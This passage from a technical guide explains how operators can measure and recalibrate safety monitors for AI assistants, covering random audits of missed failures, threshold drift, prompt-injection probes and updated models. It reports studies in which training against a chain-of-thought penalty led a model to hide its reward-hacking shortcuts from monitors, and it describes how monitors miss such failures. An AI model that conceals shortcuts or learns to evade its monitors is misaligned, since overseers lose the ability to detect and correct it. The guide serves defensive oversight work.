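Investigators' labels are recent, but they cover only cases that the system already considered risky. A standard correction gives more weight to cases that had a low chance of selection. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried it on the classifier trained only on investigators' labels, precision by card fell from 32% to 26%, though this test used a different version of the classifier, which may account for part of the drop. The correction gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraud, because those were the most likely to be selected. It helped in a control test where selection depended on the size of the payment instead of the risk of fraud.

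When a system intervenes, its operator may never learn what would have happened otherwise. If a fraud rule blocks a payment, no disputed charge can show whether the rule was right. A halted reply is easier to judge because the operator can store the text and have someone read it later. If a forecast leads the operator to switch to a stronger model, the operator can still have the original model draft the next reply without showing it to the user. This only works for one turn, since the user's next message will respond to the stronger model's reply.

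For a mild response, the operator can also skip a random 5% of interventions and compare outcomes with and without the intervention. That would be hard to justify for a response that prevents serious harm.

### Where the comparison with fraud fails

A fraudulent payment has a known value, and the cardholder has reason to report it because they want the money back. But someone manipulated by an assistant may never realize it, and a user who talks an assistant into a wrong answer has little reason to complain because they got what they wanted.

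It is dangerous to assume that a conversation went well because no user reported it. Suppose an assistant fails in 100 conversations, the monitor flags 40 of them, and users report three of the other 60. An operator who counted the unreported conversations as harmless would calculate the monitor's recall as 40 of 43 failures, or 93%, when it is actually 40%. Retraining the monitor on those labels would make it worse by teaching it that the remaining 57 failures were harmless.

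The reasons for change also differ. Fraudsters and people who write jailbreaks deliberately look for methods that the system misses. When the failure is the AI's own, there may be no opponent, and most changes come from new users, new products and model updates. However, training the AI to get lower risk scores can also teach it to fail in ways that the system misses.

### Estimating misses with a random audit

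To find out how many failures a monitor misses, the operator has to review conversations that raised no alarm. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect fraud investigators to ignore requests to check payments that look genuine, because checking them takes time away from risky ones. An operator should therefore set aside separate staff time for reviewing conversations that raised no alarm.

If conversation i had a chance π(i) of selection, each failure found in the audit stands for 1/π(i) failures:

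estimated misses = Σ 1/π(i),

where the sum runs over the failures that reviewers find. The estimate is right on average if every unflagged conversation had some chance of selection and the reviewers' labels are correct. It can't cover traffic that had no chance of review.

Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a week. The monitor flags 500, and reviewers confirm 200 of those as failures. It misses another 100 failures among the 99,500 unflagged conversations, so its true recall is 67%. Reviewers also read a random 1,000 of the unflagged conversations. Each unflagged conversation has about a 1% chance of being selected, so each failure found in the sample counts as 99.5 failures.

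| Failures found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | 95% range for recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 100% | 35–100% |
| 1 | 37% | 100 | 67% | 27–99% |
| 2 | 18% | 199 | 50% | 22–89% |
| 3 | 6% | 299 | 40% | 19–76% |

At two minutes per conversation, the audit takes 33 hours, yet it can't distinguish an excellent monitor from a poor one, and more than a third of the time it finds nothing.

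Pooling the results over time narrows the range for recall. After ten weeks, the reviewers would have read 10,000 unflagged conversations and found about ten failures, which gives a range of 52% to 81%. But pooling assumes that the AI, the monitor and the users stayed much the same for ten weeks, and one reason to run the audit is to check whether they did.

The operator can also oversample conversations that scored close to the alarm threshold, as Pinterest does with suspicious content. Suppose 4,500 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold and contain 75 of the 100 misses. If reviewers read 600 of these and 400 of the other 95,000, they will find about ten misses, instead of the one expected from a simple random sample of the same size, which helps greatly in understanding and retraining the monitor. The estimate of total misses improves much less, with its standard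 error falling from about 100 to about 80, because each miss found in the low-scoring group still counts as 237.5 misses.

It's best to mix audited conversations with flagged ones and hide the scores, so that reviewers don't dismiss a conversation because the monitor gave it a low score. A judge model can read a much larger sample than people can, but the operator then has to correct for the judge's errors. An audit also exposes private conversations that gave no cause for concern, which is a reason to keep the human-reviewed sample small.

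### How thresholds move with traffic

The same threshold can produce far more false alarms on one group of users than on another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested monitors that look for harmful requests from users. Each monitor's threshold flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On messages from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, filtered in the same way, the same monitors and thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%.

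Bringing the false positive rate back to 1% of messages on the second collection, LMSYS, required stricter thresholds, which flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. This greatly reduced recall. Karne had 344 harmful requests that a model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were worded more softly. Qwen3Guard caught 99 of these with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on WildChat, and 14 with the threshold set for the same rate on LMSYS.

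The cause of the shift is unclear. English messages made up 46% of the first collection and 79% of the second, and 28% of the messages in the second had markers in place of personal information. An operator who strips names from conversations before scoring them could accidentally cause a similar shift.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows how a monitor's training data can make this problem worse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Developers usually train probes to detect injections by comparing the moment just after the agent reads the injected text with other moments in attacked conversations. These moments also differ in how far into the conversation they occur and how much text the agent has read. A simple classifier that used only position and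 length separated them with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore added matched examples to the training data. For each attack in a set, they included the same moment from a run without the injection and a harmless notice formatted like the attack. They tested both kinds of probe on six open models in four simulated applications. The table shows medians at the default threshold of 0.5 for applications also in the training data.

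| | Standard probe | With matched examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same moment without the injection, flagged | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alike, flagged | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader, flagged | 90% | 33% |
| Second checks per million tool outputs | 315,000 | 74,000 |
| Hours of checking, at one second each | 88 | 21 |

The last two rows assume that 1% of tool outputs (the text an agent's tools return) contain an attack. A conversation monitor could learn similar shortcuts. If most capitulations in its training data come late in angry conversations, it may flag any long, angry conversation. The matched examples would be equally long and angry conversations in which the assistant held its position or accepted a valid correction.

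Even with better training data, a threshold set in one application did not carry over reliably to another. Kale and Vishwanath also tested a simple text filter, trained on the matched data, in new applications. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in the old applications, the filter caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. With a threshold set on normal outputs from the new application, it caught 87%. The matched probe, however, caught fewer attacks with the new threshold (74%) than with the old one (82%). Normal traffic from the new application is enough to control false alarms, but measuring how a new threshold affects recall requires labeled failures.

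A change in traffic can change which monitor is best. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several kinds of injection detector in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* and found that none came first on every type of data. Transformer models did best overall, but a much simpler word-based detector was competitive on harmless prompts that resembled attacks. An operator who moves a monitor to a new product should therefore reset the threshold and compare the monitor with the alternatives again.

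### When developers update the AI

A new version of the AI may fail on different requests, and a monitor that caught the old failures well may miss the new ones. This can happen even if the monitor reads only the user's message and its scores stay the same. In Karne's tests, Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of 647 softly worded harmful requests and refused the other 307. Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the requests that Gemma answered and 55% of those it refused.

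Suppose an update made Gemma answer half of the requests it used to refuse, and Qwen3Guard flagged 55% of these too. Qwen3Guard's recall on answered requests would rise from 26% to 35%, but the number of harmful requests answered without an alarm would also rise, from about 250 to about 320. An operator should therefore track the estimated number of misses as well as recall.

Old conversations are of limited use for testing a new version because the user's later messages responded to what the old version wrote. A replay is realistic only until the two versions' replies diverge. Scripted tests with known answers are more useful because a program can run them on both versions and check whether each one abandons a correct answer. These tests don't represent live traffic, but a large change in the results means the old threshold may no longer fit.

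The monitor can change too, for example when a supplier updates the model behind a judge. To detect this, the operator can keep a fixed set of labeled conversations and rescore it regularly. If a text-based monitor's scores on this set move, the monitor has changed. A probe's scores may also move because the AI was updated, which changes the activations that the probe reads.

### Training the AI against the score

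If developers reward an AI for keeping its risk score low, the AI can learn either to behave better or to behave just as badly in ways the monitor misses. Developers can't tell which from the score alone.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high mark without doing the task as intended) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

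Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives more detail. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

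This could be misleading. For example, suppose a monitor detects every shortcut the model mentions and no others, and the total number of shortcuts rises by 26%, as the signs in the solutions suggest.

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned, so detected | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned, so missed | 112 | 459 |

There are more shortcuts, and four times as many go undetected. But the number of alarms falls by 10%, so the operator would think the problem was shrinking.

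Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had raised this concern earlier in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective for detecting shortcuts than looking only at its actions and outputs, so losing that signal could make shortcuts much harder to detect.

Leaving a model's reasoning out of the penalty may not fully protect that reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes how a penalty on the final output can also affect the reasoning. A model writes its answer after its reasoning, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely. Training that rewards the answer then also reinforces the reasoning before it.

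Developers can also train against a score without including it in the reward. If they try ten versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms, they may pick the version whose failures the monitor is worst at detecting. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed shortcuts can favor misbehavior that is more likely to go undetected.

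Developers can still use confirmed failures to work out what went wrong and fix the cause. But once a score has influenced training or the choice of model, a lower score is weak evidence of better behavior. Developers therefore need a second monitor that they never use for training or selection, preferably one that uses a different signal. If alarms from the first monitor fall by half while those from the second stay level, the AI has probably learned to avoid triggering the first monitor.

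### A recalibration routine

The intervals below suit a service with about 10,000 conversations a day. A smaller one would need longer intervals to collect enough labels.

1. **Before launch:** Store a fixed set of labeled conversations and a set of scripted tests with known answers. Log the versions of the AI, its instructions, the monitor and the threshold with every score.
2. **Every day:** Compare the share of conversations flagged with its usual range, separately for each product and major language. If the monitor normally flags 1% of 10,000 independent conversations, the count should almost always be between 70 and 130. Real traffic varies more, so the previous month's counts are a better guide.
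3. **Every week:** Have reviewers read the highest-scoring conversations and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the scores. Record each conversation's chance of selection. Calculate precision at k, and add the sample to the running estimate of misses.
4. **Every month:** Refit the calibration, normally with Platt scaling, weighting each reviewed conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. Keep the latest week out of the fit and use it as a test. Adopt the new fit if its log loss is lower there and its highest scores agree better with the observed failure rates, then set the threshold again.
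5. **When the share flagged leaves its usual range:** Score the fixed set again and rerun the scripted tests. If a text-based monitor's scores on the fixed set have moved, look for a change in the monitor. If the AI's failure rate on the scripted tests has moved, look for a change in the AI. If neither has moved, the traffic has probably changed, and the threshold needs a new sample of harmless conversations.
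6. **Before updating the AI:** Run the scripted tests on the new version, retrain any probes, and score some live traffic without acting on the scores. Start a new estimate of misses when the update goes live, since the old one describes a different system.
7. **Before any training run or choice between models:** Check which monitors affect the reward or the decision. Keep at least one monitor and the random audit out of both.
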